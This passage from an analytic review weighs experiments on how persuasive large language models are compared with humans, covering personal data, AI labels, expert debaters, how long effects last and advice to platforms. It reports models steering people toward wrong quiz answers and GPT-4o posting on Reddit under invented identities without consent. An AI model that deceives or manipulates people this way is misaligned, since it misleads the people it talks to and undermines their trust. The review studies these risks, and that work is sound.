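| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics | The same model without this information | Opinion on the issue |

In a conversation, even a model without personal data learns about the other person from what they write. The large UK experiments therefore measured what the data added to information the model could pick up anyway. The same is true of GPT-4's rebuttals and conclusions in the EPFL trial. But GPT-4 wrote its openings before seeing a word from the participant, so personal data could have helped most there.

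The results also differ greatly in size. In Salvi and colleagues' linear regression, GPT-4 with personal data had an advantage of 0.36 points over ordinary humans on the five-point scale. If two-thirds of that came from the data, as the odds ratios suggest, the data added about 0.24 points, or 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This rough estimate is more than ten times the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

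Even so, the two results are compatible. By the same conversion, a gain of 0.43 points would raise the odds in the EPFL trial by about 3%, which is within the interval of −2.9% to +127.6%, near its lower end. The trial would have needed tens of thousands of people in each treatment to detect an effect that small. The Science experiments used newer models, a different country and partly different data, so they do not prove that six demographic facts helped GPT-4 as little. But they make a small benefit more likely than the large one that the EPFL estimates suggest.

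## How far the result extends beyond the experiment

However much the personal data contributed, GPT-4's advantage arose in unusual debates. Salvi and colleagues name four limitations: people argued for sides they had not chosen, the format was rigid and anonymous, the stages were short, and everyone was a paid participant recruited through Prolific. Later experiments have removed several of these limitations, mostly using models newer than GPT-4.

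### Assigned sides

Some of GPT-4's lead could come from half-hearted human opponents. A person who has to defend school uniforms without believing in them may do it badly, whereas GPT-4 will argue either side on request.

To check this, Salvi and colleagues added the opponent's own starting opinion to the statistical model, and it made no significant difference (P = 0.22). They also repeated the main analysis using only opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion. In that analysis, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds that a participant ended closer to the opponent's side by 122.8% over the baseline (95% confidence interval +6.2% to +367.3%, P = 0.03).

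If sincerity made people much better debaters, GPT-4's advantage should have shrunk in the second analysis, but the estimate rose. However, the interval runs from almost no advantage to odds more than four times as high. On the log-odds scale, it is about twice as wide as the interval for the full sample, and it is compatible with an advantage half or double the size of the headline result. Salvi and colleagues take the result to suggest that people can defend positions they do not hold "with great credibility", which is a strong conclusion to draw from so few debates. They also recommend a trial that pairs people who really disagree.

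### Whether people knew they were debating an AI

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed afterwards that their opponent was an AI. Those who debated a person did no better than chance, with 52% guessing correctly. Across all treatments, people who thought they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side (95% confidence interval +3.0% to +83.3%).

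Participants who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but the trial cannot show why, because the researchers did not vary what participants believed about their opponent. People may find it easier to concede to a machine than to a person, or they may conclude from a strong argument that an AI must have written it. When Salvi and colleagues added participants' guesses about their opponent to the statistical model, the effect of GPT-4 with personal data fell from +81.2% to +70.2% (95% confidence interval +17.8% to +146.0%) and remained significant.

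The small drop makes sense, since nearly half of the people who debated a human also thought they had faced an AI. That share was only about 27 percentage points higher in the GPT-4 debates. Even if believing the opponent was an AI raised the odds by 37.4%, a gap of that size would account for an increase of only about 9%. The adjusted figure still isn't a reliable estimate of how GPT-4 would have done if participants had thought it was human. They guessed after the debate, so if good arguments led them to identify GPT-4 as an AI, adjusting for the guess removes some of the effect the trial was trying to measure.

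An experiment can settle the causal question by keeping the arguments the same and changing only the label. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, ran one with S. Jung and describes it in *From People to Prompts* (2026). Participants discussed a matter of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and tried to talk participants out of their initial view.

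People argued less with the supposed chatbot and were persuaded more by it. They used fewer words like "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people see no point in arguing with something that cannot change its mind, and that when they don't argue, they don't rehearse the reasons for their own view.

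The chatbot's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants it could be persuaded, when they asked participants to persuade their partner, and when participants read a message they could not answer. The second condition closely resembles the EPFL trial, where everyone had to argue and try to persuade, so Tomaino's mechanism was probably weak there. It may be stronger in ordinary use, where people know they are chatting with an AI and nobody has asked them to argue back.

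Other evidence suggests that the label matters less. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which conversations with an AI changed people's beliefs whether or not they thought it was a machine. Conspiracy theories may differ from exercise routines in this respect, because people who think a question has a factual answer have less reason to care whether their partner can be persuaded.

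### Stronger human opponents

GPT-4's human opponents were a weak benchmark because they were lay people with little time and no bonus for persuading anyone.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) added the incentive missing from the EPFL trial by paying human persuaders when they succeeded. (Earlier versions of the paper list Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were rewarded for correct answers. In a live chat, a partner tried to steer them to an answer that the researchers had picked, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

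Claude's lead was largest when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat people only when arguing for wrong answers and was not significantly better overall. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' performance held steady. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers learned to discount a partner they had caught being wrong. Each EPFL participant debated only once, so the trial measured GPT-4 only in a first encounter, which is when the models in the quiz did best.

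Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other universities published a much harder test in 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Participants did not have to defend an assigned side before hearing from the persuader, which removes the EPFL trial's biggest source of self-persuasion.

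| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points moved, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
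| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over coached debaters comes from their own experiment, and the other figures come from a pooled analysis, so the last two columns do not add up to the same total in every row.

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policies everyone would argue about. The top four persuaders in most groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Even so, the debaters did not out-persuade the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

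Coaching let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their 1.0-point improvement was not significant.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limit, its factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The comparison of 13 averages is only a correlation, but together with the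 experimental limit on length and speed, it is good evidence that AI beat the experts by supplying more information.

Volume of text does not explain why GPT-4 was more persuasive in the EPFL trial. It wrote less than its human opponents, and both sides had the same number of turns.

The two results are compatible, though, because the human opponents were so different. The slowed-down AI matched coached champions, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, about five points more than random lay people did. This comparison across experiments is rough, but it suggests that an AI limited to short messages can still be clearly more persuasive than the sort of person GPT-4 faced. The 2026 experiments therefore make the EPFL result more believable. They also suggest that the gap would have been wider without the length limit, at least with a recent model.

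In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The EPFL trial measured only opinions, so this is useful evidence that the AI's advantage can extend to actions, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is a very small sacrifice.

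Earlier research found no such advantage on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including both GPT-4 treatments from the EPFL trial. The average difference between models and people was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But about 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

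Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the literature search ended in May 2025. After accounting for model and subject, Hölbling and colleagues found that models did better in conversation than in single messages. They warn that an analysis with that many factors and only 12 results may fit noise. The average fairly summarizes the first few years of research, but it is a poor guide to what a recent model can do in a live chat.

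### How long the effect lasts

Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only once after the debate, within minutes, so it is unknown whether any changes of opinion among their 900 participants lasted a week.

The best evidence on persistence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, participants made a new decision about giving about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

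If GPT-4's advantage faded at the same rate, its 0.36-point lead over ordinary humans on the five-point scale would shrink to about 0.1, too little for a trial of that size to detect. If anything, the advantage would fade faster, because the 2026 conversations were typically longer than the debates and contained far more information.

The follow-up also helps test whether participants in such studies just report what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who agreed only to be polite would be unlikely to still report the same opinion ten months later. Some of the opinion change therefore seems real and lasting, although most of the immediate effect disappears.

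### Outside the laboratory

Salvi and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive such models are "in the wild". Real arguments online have no timed stages, and people can leave at any time. Prolific's users also differ from the wider public. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 49 subgroups in the 2026 experiments and found that AI's lead was significant in 45 of them. This suggests that the lead does not depend much on age or politics, but everyone in those subgroups had also signed up to take part.

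Researchers at the University of Zurich tested GPT-4o in a real setting by having it post, without users' consent, from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They scrapped the study after a public backlash. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organization Forethought, that the accounts seem to have ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In an OpenAI test, by contrast, paid raters had placed GPT-4o's arguments on similar posts at about the 78th percentile.

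The Reddit accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Their success may owe as much to these invented experiences as to their arguments, and r/ChangeMyView attracts people who are willing to be persuaded. Even so, the people they replied to were unpaid and had started the conversations themselves, and GPT-4o apparently did very well. Linch thinks the deception makes the result more realistic, since people who misuse persuasive AI will also lie.

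Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Tadepalli's explanation, given in the essay's subtitle, is that AIs "can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch gives more weight to real-world impressions than to experiments, and guesses that AI is better at persuasion, broadly defined, than an ordinary person but worse than a typical professional.

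Cost estimates also suggest that the obstacle is reaching enough people. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on research that estimated the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods, although the traditional methods scaled better.

However, the lack of visible effects is weak evidence against the experiments' results. If 1% of voters had a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments and kept a shift of 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.02 points, which no poll could detect. AI can therefore persuade better than people in a ten-minute debate and still have no noticeable influence on an election.

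A stronger reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that some chatbots already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have to find voters and keep them reading, as a campaign does, and it can decide which positions its models will argue for. It is unknown whether regular conversations would change people's opinions lastingly. The fading advantage in Liu and colleagues' quiz suggests that people may grow wary, at least of a chatbot they catch misleading them.

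### The advice to online platforms

Salvi and colleagues urge online platforms to do more to counter AI-driven persuasion. They worry about disinformation campaigns that use the data people leave online to tailor a chatbot to each target. One defense they consider promising is to have language models write similarly personalized replies for bystanders who might believe the disinformation.

The trial supports the general concern that chatbots are persuasive better than the specific concern that personal data makes them more so, because since the correction it no longer shows that such data helped GPT-4. The later experiments also make it likely that current models can out-argue ordinary people without personal data. A platform that focused on keeping this data from chatbots could therefore leave most of the problem unaddressed. It is also uncertain whether personalizing counterarguments would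 make them more persuasive.

The trial's results raise doubts about labeling AI accounts, the most obvious countermeasure, though the trial did not test any countermeasures. Most people who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, and it still had the advantage. If Tomaino is right, a label could even make people argue back less. Honest labels would prevent impersonation like that in the Zurich experiment, but platforms should not count on them to make an AI's arguments less persuasive.
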